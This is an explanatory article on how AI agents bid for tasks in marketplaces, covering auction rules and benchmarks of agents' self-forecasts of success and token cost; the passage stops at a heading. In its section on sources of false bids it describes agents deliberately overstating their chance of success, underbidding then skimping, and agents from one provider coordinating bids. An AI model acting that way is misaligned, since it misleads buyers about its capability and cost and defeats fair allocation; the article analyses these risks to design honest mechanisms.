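# Honest reporting of capability and cost when AI agents bid for tasks

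## What an agent states when it bids for a task, and how the statement can be false

In a task auction, AI agents bid to perform a task, and a rule picks the winner and sets the payment. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can carry out multi-step work such as repairing a software fault or compiling a report. The buyer posts a description of the job, and agents reply with a price and some indication, in numbers or prose, of how likely they are to complete it. The buyer, or a platform acting for the buyer, has to choose among these offers before there is any work to inspect. If the offers are false, the job goes to the wrong agent or costs more than it should. Public bodies that buy roads and school meals by auction have long had the same problem with human contractors, and much of the theory comes from those auctions.

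### From the Contract Net to agent marketplaces

Programs were bidding for work long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors, or nodes, that divide up a large problem by bidding for parts of it. A node with a task to hand out broadcasts a description of the task, along with which nodes may bid, what a bid should contain, and when bidding closes. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid on the most attractive. The announcing node then ranks the bids and awards the contract. In Smith's main example, the task is to gather sensor signals for a map of vehicle traffic, and a bid lists the bidder's position and sensors, but no price or chance of success. In an older scheme that Smith credits, a bid was the amount of spare memory in the node.

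Smith's nodes have no reason to misreport what they can do, because they work on one shared problem and keep no profit. A node that exaggerated its sensors would only make their shared map less accurate. Each node even checks for itself whether it meets the conditions for bidding.

The marketplaces of 2026 keep Smith's sequence of announcement, bid and award, but their bidders have different owners and earn money. One of them, the NEAR Agent Market, has run since February 2026, when The Cryptonomist's *NEAR AI agents power new decentralized marketplace for autonomous economic transactions* (2026) covered its launch. According to NEAR AI's *Agent Market Skill*, the instructions that agents read to use the market, a bid has fields for an amount, an estimated delivery time and a free-text proposal. When the requester picks a bid, the platform locks that amount in escrow (an account neither side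 can touch while the job runs), then pays the agent once the requester accepts the work. There is no field for the chance of success, though the instructions advise workers to "Bid only on work you can finish".

The sums are small. In *Write blog post*, a requester called growth_hacker offered 20 NEAR tokens for an article on agent marketplaces and received 12 bids. According to the job description, the whole market had 494 agents, about 2,000 jobs and 12,000 NEAR in payments, or about 6 NEAR per job.

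A bid on OpenTask, an early-stage market where agents hire other agents, includes a price, a delivery time, a plan of work and, if the buyer has set capability requirements, at least one "capability claim". Each claim must cite an entry in the bidder's profile, but the bidder wrote that entry too, so one claim by the bidder is supported by another.

The crypto exchange OKX opened a larger venture, OKX AI, in beta on June 30, 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list agents with fixed services and prices in one half of the platform, and agents post work in the other. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reported that agents bid on the posted jobs, and that escrow and dispute resolution were still to come. Castro also noted that the token of Virtuals Protocol, one of the first agent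 marketplaces in crypto, lost roughly 86% of its price as usage declined. Task auctions for AI agents therefore exist, but they are new and may not last in their present form.

Agents also advertise themselves outside any particular auction. In April 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents of different makers. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a possible basis for outsourcing between agents. An A2A agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file that lists its skills. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and tags. The developer fills in the required fields, which include neither a price nor a success rate.

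De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, pointed out that A2A assumes the two agents already trust each other, so they proposed three public blockchain registries, for identity, reputation and independent validation of work. The identity registry ties a listing to an agent but does not guarantee that the listing is true. CryptoSlate quotes the specification's warning that advertised capabilities "might be non-functional or malicious". Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and counted more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service address. They found no working deployment of the validation registry.

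So far, auctions in which agents state their chance of success as a number seem to exist only in proposals and experiments. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform modeled on online advertising auctions. In its example, three groups of agents compete to arrange a business trip to Beijing, with stated success rates of 85%, 90% and 95%. The paper requires that agents have no incentive to misrepresent their capabilities or overstate their costs, which is the right requirement but hard to meet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) is a more general proposal for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Researchers have also built artificial markets to observe how agents bid. In *Diagon* (2026), language-model agents submit sealed bids made up of a price and a free-text proposal. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), they bid prices in a simulated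 freelance market where clients weigh price against reputation.

### Cost and chance of success

In its bid, an agent can tell the buyer its cost of attempting the task and the probability that it will complete the task, neither of which the buyer knows. For a language-model agent, the cost is largely the charge for the text it processes and produces, counted in units called tokens. The probability of completion that an agent reports before it starts is called a success estimate.

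An agent's capability and cost on a given task seem to be private information, even though there are few leading AI models and a platform could test them all. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents can take part in markets, raises this objection and gives two answers. Knowing a model in general does not tell anyone how well it will do on a particular task or how many tokens it will use. An agent also includes the software around the model, the environment it runs in and any data its operator has supplied, and an outsider sees little of that. But the paper also notes that bidding adds little if an agent's self-assessment merely repeats what the buyer already knows.

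After the task, the buyer normally learns whether the work was good, but one result is little evidence of the agent's chance of success. An agent that claims a 95% chance but really has a 50% chance will still succeed half the time, and will look honest when it does. The buyer may never learn the agent's cost, because only the agent's operator sees the bills.

### Three bidders for one task

Suppose a task is worth $10 to the buyer if completed and nothing otherwise, and three agents can attempt it. The expected surplus from giving the task to an agent is $10 times the agent's chance of success, minus the agent's cost, which it incurs even if it fails.

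| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value of the work | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 0.90 | $9.00 | $7.00 |
| B | $1 | 0.50 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| C | $3 | 0.95 | $9.50 | $6.50 |

A should win, although B is cheaper and C is more reliable. If B claims a chance of 0.95, its apparent surplus rises to $9.50 − $1 = $8.50, the highest of the three, and B wins. B's real chance is still 0.5, so the expected surplus is $4, which is $3 less than if A had won.

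Leaving out success estimates, as the NEAR market does, does not get rid of the problem. If every agent asked for its cost and the buyer took the lowest price, B would win without telling any lie. Payment on success alone changes the prices but not the winner. Fradkin and Krishnan give the price at which an agent just breaks even under such a contract:

b* = (c + k(1 − p)) / p

Here c is the agent's cost, p its chance of success and k the penalty it pays if it fails. With no penalty, the breakeven prices are $2.22 for A, $2.00 for B and $3.16 for C, so B still looks cheapest. With a penalty of $2, the figure in Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation, they become $2.44, $4.00 and $3.26, and A is cheapest. The meaning of a low price therefore depends heavily on the penalty for failure.

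### How the rule sets the payment

Under a first-price rule, the best bid wins and the buyer pays the winner what it asked. An agent that asks only for its cost makes no profit, so it asks for more, by an amount that depends on its guess about its rivals. Suppose the auction ranks bids by apparent surplus, all success estimates are honest, and B and C ask for their costs. A could then ask for up to $2.49 and still beat C. The NEAR market resembles a first-price rule in that the winner's own price determines the payment, but the requester chooses the winner by judgement.

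Under a second-price rule, the best bid wins and the best losing bid sets the payment. In the example, the best losing bid is C's, which would leave the buyer a surplus of $6.50. The buyer pays A $9.00 − $6.50 = $2.50, so that the surplus is the same $6.50. A's price affects whether A wins but not how much A is paid, so A gains nothing by inflating it.

A reserve price is the most a buyer will pay. It protects a buyer who has few bidders, and it can take the place of a second bidder, as when Fradkin and Krishnan ran auctions in which a single agent bid against a randomly drawn reserve. The "reference budget" in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* is less strict, because agents may bid above it.

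A rule is truthful if reporting honestly is each bidder's best choice whatever the others do. The second-price rule is truthful when bidders report only their costs, but not when they also report success estimates and the buyer pays regardless of the result. If B claims a 0.95 chance of success, the best losing bid is A's, at $7, so the buyer pays B $9.50 − $7.00 = $2.50. B spends $1 and keeps $1.50. The buyer expects to gain $8.50 − $1.50 = $7.00 but on average gains $5.00 − $2.50 = $2.50.

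### Four sources of false bids

**Poor self-knowledge.** B may sincerely but wrongly believe that its chance of success is 0.95. This is plausible, since Fradkin and Krishnan found that six recent models were poor at forecasting both their success and their token use. An agent can also underestimate its chance. If A reported 0.6, its apparent surplus would fall to $4, C would win, and 50 cents of surplus would be lost.

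**Deliberate overstatement.** B may know that its chance of success is 0.5 and report 0.95 because the higher figure wins the job. The buyer can't tell from a single bid whether B is lying or sincerely mistaken. Better payment terms can remove the gain from lying, but they can't give a mistaken agent the knowledge it lacks.

An underbid is a bid below the agent's expected cost of doing the task. Suppose C asks for $1.50 under a first-price rule. With its honest estimate of 0.95, its apparent surplus is $8, so it beats A and expects to lose $1.50 on the job. C may have miscounted its tokens, or it may be accepting an early loss to build a reputation, since in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* a record of recent paid work helps an agent win later jobs. The buyer gets a bargain if C does the work properly, but C may skimp or give up halfway. The NEAR market cancels an assignment if the agent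 has submitted nothing by 24 hours after its promised time, but by then the buyer has lost the time.

**Coordination among bidders.** Suppose A and C collude under the second-price rule and C stays out. B, with a surplus of $4, becomes the best loser, so A's payment rises from $2.50 to $5 and the buyer's expected share drops from $6.50 to $4. Everything A reported was true, so a check of the winning bid would find nothing wrong. A reserve price of $3 would have capped the buyer's loss at 50 cents. Bhatt and colleagues mention this weakness to collusion in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a well-known family of truthful auctions. Bidders may also reach such prices without any agreement, each having learned that undercutting is unprofitable, which economists call tacit collusion.

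### Two meanings of "agents from one provider"

Coordination is easiest to suspect when the bidders come from the same source, which can mean either the same provider or the same base model. A provider here is the company or person that supplies and controls one or more bidding agents. A base model is the AI model an agent runs on.

If one provider controls both A and C, it can set both bids without any agreement between them. Existing systems make this possible. On the NEAR market, an agent can register in a single step, and the field that names another agent as its owner is optional, so a provider can leave it blank and make its agents look unrelated. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents registered on Ethereum. They attribute part of that concentration to platforms that register agents and distribute the identities, so a wallet holding many agents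 does not prove that a single bidder controls them.

Agents with different owners can also run on the same base model. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, divides the suppliers of agents into firms that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and firms that adapt models built by others, such as Harvey and Sierra. Two firms that adapt the same model may genuinely compete and never communicate, but their agents may still misjudge a task in the same direction or settle on similar prices because they rely on the same model. A register of owners would not reveal this connection, so a buyer would have to ask which model each bidder runs on.

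## Measuring how well agents predict their own success and cost

A buyer can learn much more about how well an agent predicts its own success and cost from a hundred test tasks than from one bid. Before each task, the tester asks the agent to estimate how likely it is to succeed and how much it will spend. The agent then attempts the task, and the tester records whether it succeeded and what it spent. After all the tasks, the tester scores both sets of forecasts against the results.

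It matters when an agent predicts its success, because it can solve a small task while reasoning about its chances. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) therefore turned off the models' hidden reasoning when testing them on short programming tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks and let agents read the code they would have to repair, but not run or change it.

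### Four scores for a success estimate

Suppose agents X and Y attempt the same five tasks. Both solve the first four and fail the fifth, but they state different success estimates beforehand.

| Task | Result | X's estimate | Y's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Success | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Failure | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between estimate and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. X's gap is 0.2 on each success and 0.8 on the failure, so its score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Y's gap is 0.1 on each success and 0.4 on the failure, so its score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.04.

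A Brier score means little until we know how hard the tasks were to predict. Skill compares it with the score from predicting the overall success rate for every task. Here that rate is 80%, which gives a base-rate score of 0.16. Skill is 1 minus the agent's score divided by the base-rate score, so X has a skill of 0 and Y has 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. If skill is negative, the buyer would do better to ignore the agent's estimates and use its average success rate.

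Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the estimates into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. X estimated 0.8 and succeeded 80% of the time, so its error is 0. Y had a gap of 0.1 on four-fifths of its tasks and 0.4 on the rest, so its error is 0.1 × 4/5 + 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.16.

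AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an agent's estimates separate the tasks it completes from the tasks it fails. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. X scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Y scores 1. If Y had estimated 0.3 on the first task, it would have ranked three of the four success-failure pairs correctly and scored 0.75.

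So only Y's estimates give the buyer any information about a particular task, even though X is perfectly calibrated and Y is not. Suppose two agents can each solve half of a buyer's tasks, and each solves exactly the ones the other can't. If both always report a 0.5 chance of success, they are perfectly calibrated, but the buyer can only pick at random, and on average half the tasks fail. If each reports 0.7 on the tasks it can solve and 0.6 on the rest, both are badly calibrated, but the buyer gets every task done by picking the agent with the higher estimate. Fradkin, in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a blog post written with Krishnan, writes that "a bidder can be right on average and still useless for allocation".

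Poor calibration is also the easier fault to correct from outside. When Kaddour's team asked GPT-5.2-Codex to judge finished repairs, its calibration error was 0.42. They cut the error to 0.01 by fitting a curve from stated to actual success rates. But this kind of correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at a poor 0.58.

### MarketBench

MarketBench (Fradkin and Krishnan, April 2026) uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python software, where automated tests decide whether a fix works. Six models read each task and estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens they would use.

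| Model | Actual success rate | Average success estimate | Skill | Tokens used | Tokens forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | −0.111 | 55,969 | 1,801 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | +0.060 | 35,820 | 14,774 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | +0.018 | 53,085 | 18,333 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −0.111 | 3,970 | 2,647 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −0.195 | 25,036 | 2,909 |
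| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −0.305 | 28,276 | 2,595 |

The models were about equally good at the work, but their average estimates of their own success ranged from 61% to 93%. On 93 tasks, luck can easily move a success rate by 8 points, so it could explain the small gaps between estimated and actual success for the two Claude models. The gaps for Gemini and the GPT models are too big to be explained by luck.

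Only the Claude models had positive skill, and it was small. GPT-5.2's skill of −0.195 is almost the same as it would have scored by answering 63.2% every time, so it gained nothing by varying its estimate from task to task. GPT-5-mini would have scored much better, about −0.10, with a constant estimate.

Every model forecast too few tokens. The median forecast was about a fifth of actual use, and for Gemini about a fiftieth, according to Fradkin. (The main text of the paper gives the fiftieth as the figure for all six models, but its appendix agrees with the blog post.)

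Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids with their breakeven formula, using the forecast token cost and a $2 penalty for failure. If an attempt costs 5 cents, Gemini's average success estimate of 0.929 gives a bid of (0.05 + 2 × 0.071) / 0.929, or about $0.21. GPT-5.2's average of 0.632 gives a bid of about $1.24.

Each auction had only one bidder, which won if its bid was below a random reserve price between $0 and $1. A winning bidder was paid the reserve price, so a model's best policy, given its forecasts, was to bid its breakeven price. A model with a forecast success probability below about 0.67 could never win this way, however low its costs, because the penalty alone pushed its bid above $1. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions, while Gemini won 84.6%.

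Fradkin and Krishnan calculated what each model would have earned if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve and bid only on those. GPT-5.2 made $0.006 per task out of a possible $0.385, and Claude Opus 4.5 made $0.080 out of $0.260. Gemini, the most overconfident model, earned the most, making $0.303 out of $0.391.

Overconfidence could plausibly be profitable here. All six models could do most of the work, so it was worth winning, and the cautious models bid too high to win it. But Gemini's profit is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty for failure. Gemini failed 18 of the 93 tasks. If it won the bidding on those tasks as often as on the rest, penalties would have cost it about 33 cents per task, while payments for success could have brought in only about 40 cents. The published figure therefore seems to leave out most of the penalty, and Gemini might not have come first with penalties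 counted in full. It also didn't win any task from a rival, because no two models ever bid for the same one.

### A card with the agent's own history

Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a short summary of its past results. The summary listed the model's success rate on the other tasks in the set, its average predicted chance of success on them, and how far it had underestimated its token use. It also included figures for the task's software project when there were enough other tasks from that project. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's summary showed that it had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks after predicting 76.6%, and had used 2.4 times the tokens it forecast.

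The average estimate across all six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%, and calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Skill improved from −0.107 to −0.022, still slightly worse than always stating the average. The typical token forecast rose only from 19% to 25% of actual use. Average profit in the simulated auctions fell from $0.085 to $0.082. This is what one would expect if the card mainly corrects averages. It moved work from Gemini to the OpenAI models but did little to help agents tell tasks apart.

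### Bidding against a central router

In a separate experiment, the six models competed for 50 tasks. For each task, they submitted a price and a success estimate, and a formula picked the winner. If the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. Together, the models solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts solved 24. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3), and the market also had more models to draw on.

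Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router to separate the effect of bidding from the effect of using a variety of models. GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and the list of available models, then assigned the work. The models solved 27 tasks with the router, 23 in a new run of the market meant as the matching comparison, and 28 in a version of the market where each bidder started from its own past record.

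The market rerun had nominally the same set-up as the first run but scored six tasks lower out of 50. The router's score of 27 falls between the two market scores, so the experiment can't settle whether routing beats bidding. It does give reason to doubt that the bids carried much information. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of the drop in the rerun to Gemini, whose aggressive bids won it tasks that other models would have done better.

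### Overconfident agents offered nine contracts

A wrong estimate does less harm if the agent doesn't act on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Before deciding, the model stated its chance of success and could see the results of all its earlier contracts.

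The researchers picked the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, and one that predicted its own successes perfectly would accept half and earn 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers repeated the series 512 times.

Every model was overconfident, and remained so after nine contracts despite evidence that it failed about half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, kept accepting contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, it took only about half of what it was offered. Its profits rose mainly because it declined more often, and it did not get any better at telling which tasks it could solve.

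The models decided fairly sensibly given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that the choices fitted a standard model of rational choice with some aversion to risk. A model that believes it has an 80% chance of success should accept, because it expects to make 60 cents. If the real chance is 50%, it will only break even on average, but the mistake is in its estimate, not its decision. This suggests that agents with better estimates would also bid better in task auctions. For now, errors in their estimates carry over into their bids.

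Starting the work doesn't reliably correct an agent's estimate either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of 499 longer software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

### Why the tests disagree about overconfidence

Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, while five of the six models on MarketBench underestimated their success rates on average. This difference seems to come mainly from task difficulty, though the two studies also tested only partly overlapping sets of models. Kaddour and colleagues tested models closely related to three of those on MarketBench, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair typically changes several files.

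| Model | Estimate and actual rate, MarketBench | Estimate and actual rate, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on SWE-bench Pro) | 63% and 81% | 70% and 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% and 81% | 99% and 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% and 81% | 64% and 27% |

On the harder tasks, success rates fell by 46 to 59 points. Claude's average estimate fell by about 12 points, and the other two models' averages rose. Because the estimates barely respond to difficulty, the same model underestimates its success on easy tasks and overestimates it on hard ones. A buyer who scaled up GPT-5.2's estimates because they were too low on easy tasks would make them even less accurate on hard ones.

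The agent's tools may also explain part of the gap. The MarketBench question did not specify what tools the agent would have, and the success rates came from a well-equipped environment where the agent could run tests and revise its work. On 50 of those tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74% in that environment but only 48% in one with fewer tools, even with two attempts. An estimate of 63% may have been reasonable for a model that had not been told which environment it would have. A buyer who wants a meaningful estimate should describe the environment along with the task.

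Asking several agents doesn't protect against wrong predictions. On SWE-bench Pro, the three models in Kaddour's test agreed 87% of the time about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models still overrate their work. *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. These models had far more information than a bidder has before starting work. As in the other calibration tests, they also could not win a contract by exaggerating.

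### Forecasting tokens and time

A cost forecast is an amount, so the simplest score is the ratio of forecast to actual cost. An agent that forecasts 10,000 tokens and uses 40,000 has a ratio of 0.25. A tester should also check whether the agent forecasts higher costs for the tasks that do cost more, since a platform can correct forecasts that are always too low by the same factor.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software repairs, four times each, and separately asked each model to inspect the code and forecast its token use. All eight underestimated their use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use.

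Some of this error is unavoidable. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs at the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. An agent rereads its history at each step, so an early detour makes every later step more expensive. No single estimate can be right for all four runs, so a buyer can ask only for a good average or a range.

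Forecasting also costs money. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast cost about 32% as much as the task, so six such bidders would together spend nearly twice the cost of the task before any of them started it. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, but the forecasts of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for ranges instead. At each step of a recorded run, the models had to give a lower and upper limit for the resources still needed, or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models guessed too low more often than too high. The best model's range contained the true figure about half the time, and most models did much worse. They also recognized failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible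 more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

When forecasting time, the newest models err in the other direction, usually predicting that tasks will take longer than they do. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three of them how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too long for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Sol's forecasts rose with the actual running time and were fairly consistently about three times too long, so a platform could correct them by dividing by three.

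How much a cost error matters depends on the contract. Under MarketBench's terms, an agent that estimates a 0.9 chance of success and a token cost of 5 cents should bid $0.28. If it underestimates the token cost at 1 cent, it bids $0.23. If it gets the cost right but its true chance of success is 0.8, it should have bid $0.56. When tokens are cheap and failure is expensive, a modest error about success matters more than a fivefold error about cost. On long jobs with large token bills, the cost error could easily matter more.

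A platform can make this forecast without relying on the agent. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts the remaining token use from the run so far, without querying a language model. A buyer can use the prediction as a warning during a job, but it comes too late to help choose the bidder.

### Training agents to judge themselves

A history card changes only what the model reads, but developers can also train the model itself by rewarding estimates that match its results. The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the model does best on average by stating its true belief. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared distance between estimate and result, where lower is better. If an agent's chance of success is 0.7, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying 1 gives 0.30. If the distance were not squared, saying 0.7 would give 0.42 and saying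 1 only 0.30, so the agent would learn to exaggerate.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that some earlier training methods used rewards that were not proper and so did not necessarily encourage good calibration. A 2025 method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, combines a proper rule with a reward for correct answers. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the method's developers proved that for one class of proper rules, this combination encourages answers that are both accurate and well calibrated.

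That method scores single answers, but a bidder has to predict the result of a whole job. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on simulated household tasks and scored the confidence it stated at every step against the final result. The model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate on the tasks did not drop. Most of the gain came from identifying at the start which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. The first ability matters more in an auction, because the buyer needs the estimate before the attempt begins.

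Training an agent to assess its own ability can also damage that ability. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, taught six small models to decide, before answering a mathematics or science question, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger model. Models trained to copy the correct decisions kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, preserved almost all of the original performance.

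Testers should check individual decisions as well as averages. One model, trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations, chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question. The same base model trained with reinforcement learning got 87.8% of these decisions right.

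Predicting cost seems harder to teach than judging feasibility. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether a task was still feasible, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training on cost, the cost ranges it predicted still contained the true cost at most 47% of the time. None of the models in these training experiments had more than 14 billion parameters, so we don't yet know how much the leading models would gain.

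## Choosing a price rule when only costs are private

Agents misjudge both their chance of success and their costs, but a payment rule can handle costs more easily. Suppose for now that every bidder will certainly complete the task, and that the buyer knows everything relevant about each bidder except its cost. In the earlier example, B would then be the right choice because its cost is $1, compared with $2 for A and $3 for C.

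### Why honesty pays under the second-price rule

Under the second-price rule, B would receive $2, the amount of A's bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) proposed this rule for sealed-bid sales and contracts and argued that no bidder could do better than by bidding honestly.

An agent has cost c, and the lowest rival bid is r. If the agent bids c, it wins whenever r is above c and earns r − c. Otherwise it earns nothing.

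A bid above c changes the result only if r lies between c and the bid. The agent then loses a task on which it would have earned r − c. If r is above the bid, the agent still wins and receives r, and if r is below c, it loses either way.

A bid below c changes the result only if r lies between the bid and c. The agent then wins, but receives r, which is less than its cost. Here are the possibilities for an agent with a cost of $0.40:

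| Lowest rival bid | Profit from bidding $0.40 | Profit from bidding $0.60 | Profit from bidding $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | $0 | $0.10 |
| $0.30 | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| $0.10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The honest bid is at least as good as the others in every row, so the agent doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. Vickrey counted this as a major advantage, because bidders save the expense of studying the market. If the winner were paid the third-lowest bid instead, agents would bid below cost, since the payment would usually be well above their own bid, and they would have to guess what their rivals will do again.

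The proof covers only what an agent believes about its cost. An agent that underestimates its token use, as the MarketBench models did, can bid honestly and still lose money.

The second-price rule also requires bidders to trust whoever runs the auction. If B bids $1 and A bids $2, a dishonest buyer could invent a bid of $1.01 and save 99 cents. Vickrey proposed that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and that the winner see the bid that set its price. A platform could be that third party if it had no stake in the price.

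### How much agents add under the first-price rule

Under the first-price rule, agents ask for more than their cost, which auction theorists call shading. Suppose n agents have independent costs, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts no bid above 1.

An agent with cost c has to choose a bid x. Suppose it expects each rival's markup to shrink steadily as the rival's cost approaches 1, so that a rival with cost t bids 1 − k(1 − t) for some fraction k. A bid of x then beats any one rival with probability (1 − x)/k, and beats all n − 1 of them with that probability raised to the power n − 1. The agent's expected profit is

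(x − c) × ((1 − x)/k)^(n − 1)

A higher bid raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = (n − 1)(x − c), so the best bid is

b(c) = c + (1 − c)/n

The answer does not depend on k, and it has the same form as the rivals' assumed bids, with k = (n − 1)/n. So if all the agents bid this way, none can gain by changing its bid, which makes this an equilibrium. Vickrey derived the corresponding result for sales, where each bidder offers (n − 1)/n of what the object is worth to it.

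With a cost of 0.4 and one rival, an agent should bid 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.70. It wins 60% of the time and makes 0.30 when it wins, for an expected profit of 0.18. A bid of 0.60 would win 80% of the time and a bid of 0.80 would win 40%, but the expected profit from either would be only 0.16. With four rivals, the best bid falls to 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52.

These bids overstate costs, but agents with lower costs always bid less, so the agent with the lowest cost wins. A buyer who knew the number of bidders and the distribution of costs could work out each agent's cost from its bid.

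### When both rules cost the buyer the same

The buyer pays the same on average under either rule. Under the second-price rule the buyer pays more than the lowest bid, but under the first-price rule the lowest bid is higher. The average lowest cost among n agents is 1/(n + 1), and an agent with that cost bids 2/(n + 1) under the first-price rule. The second-lowest cost, which sets the payment under the second-price rule, also averages 2/(n + 1). The average payment is therefore 0.67 with two agents and 0.33 with five.

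As Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain, a first-price bidder in effect assumes that its own figure is the best and bids the average second-best figure. If an agent's cost is 0.4 and its only rival's cost is higher, the rival's cost averages 0.70, which equals the agent's first-price bid.

In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) proved a much more general version, the revenue-equivalence theorem. In procurement, two auctions cost the buyer the same on average if they choose the same agent for every set of costs and give an agent with the highest possible cost the same expected profit, normally zero. The theorem also assumes that agents' costs are independent and that everyone cares only about average profit, not risk.

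Vickrey calculated that in this example, with two bidders, the variance of the price is four times as high under the second-price rule as under the first-price rule. With five bidders, it is 2.5 times as high. A buyer with a fixed budget might prefer the first-price rule for that reason alone.

Independence of costs is doubtful for AI agents, because two agents built on the same base model will probably find the same tasks expensive. In principle, the buyer can use this correlation to reduce the agents' profit. In Myerson's example with correlated values, the auctioneer adds side bets on what the other bidder reports, which reduces the bidders' expected profit to zero.

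The two rules can also pick different winners if the agents' costs come from different ranges. Suppose everyone knows that one agent's cost is 0.20, while its rival's is private and could be anything from 0 to 1. Vickrey solved the equivalent sale under the first-price rule. In the procurement version of his solution, the agent with the known cost randomizes its bid between 0.36 and 0.60, because its rival could undercut any predictable bid. A rival with a cost of 0.25 would never win under the second-price rule, but under the first-price rule it bids about 0.41 and wins about 80% of the time, even though its cost is higher.

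But the buyer in this example pays less under the first-price rule, about 0.43 on average compared with 0.52 under the second-price rule. If the known cost were above roughly 0.57, the second-price rule would be cheaper. So when agents differ, the second-price rule reliably picks the cheapest agent but may not give the buyer the lowest price.

### Setting the reserve price

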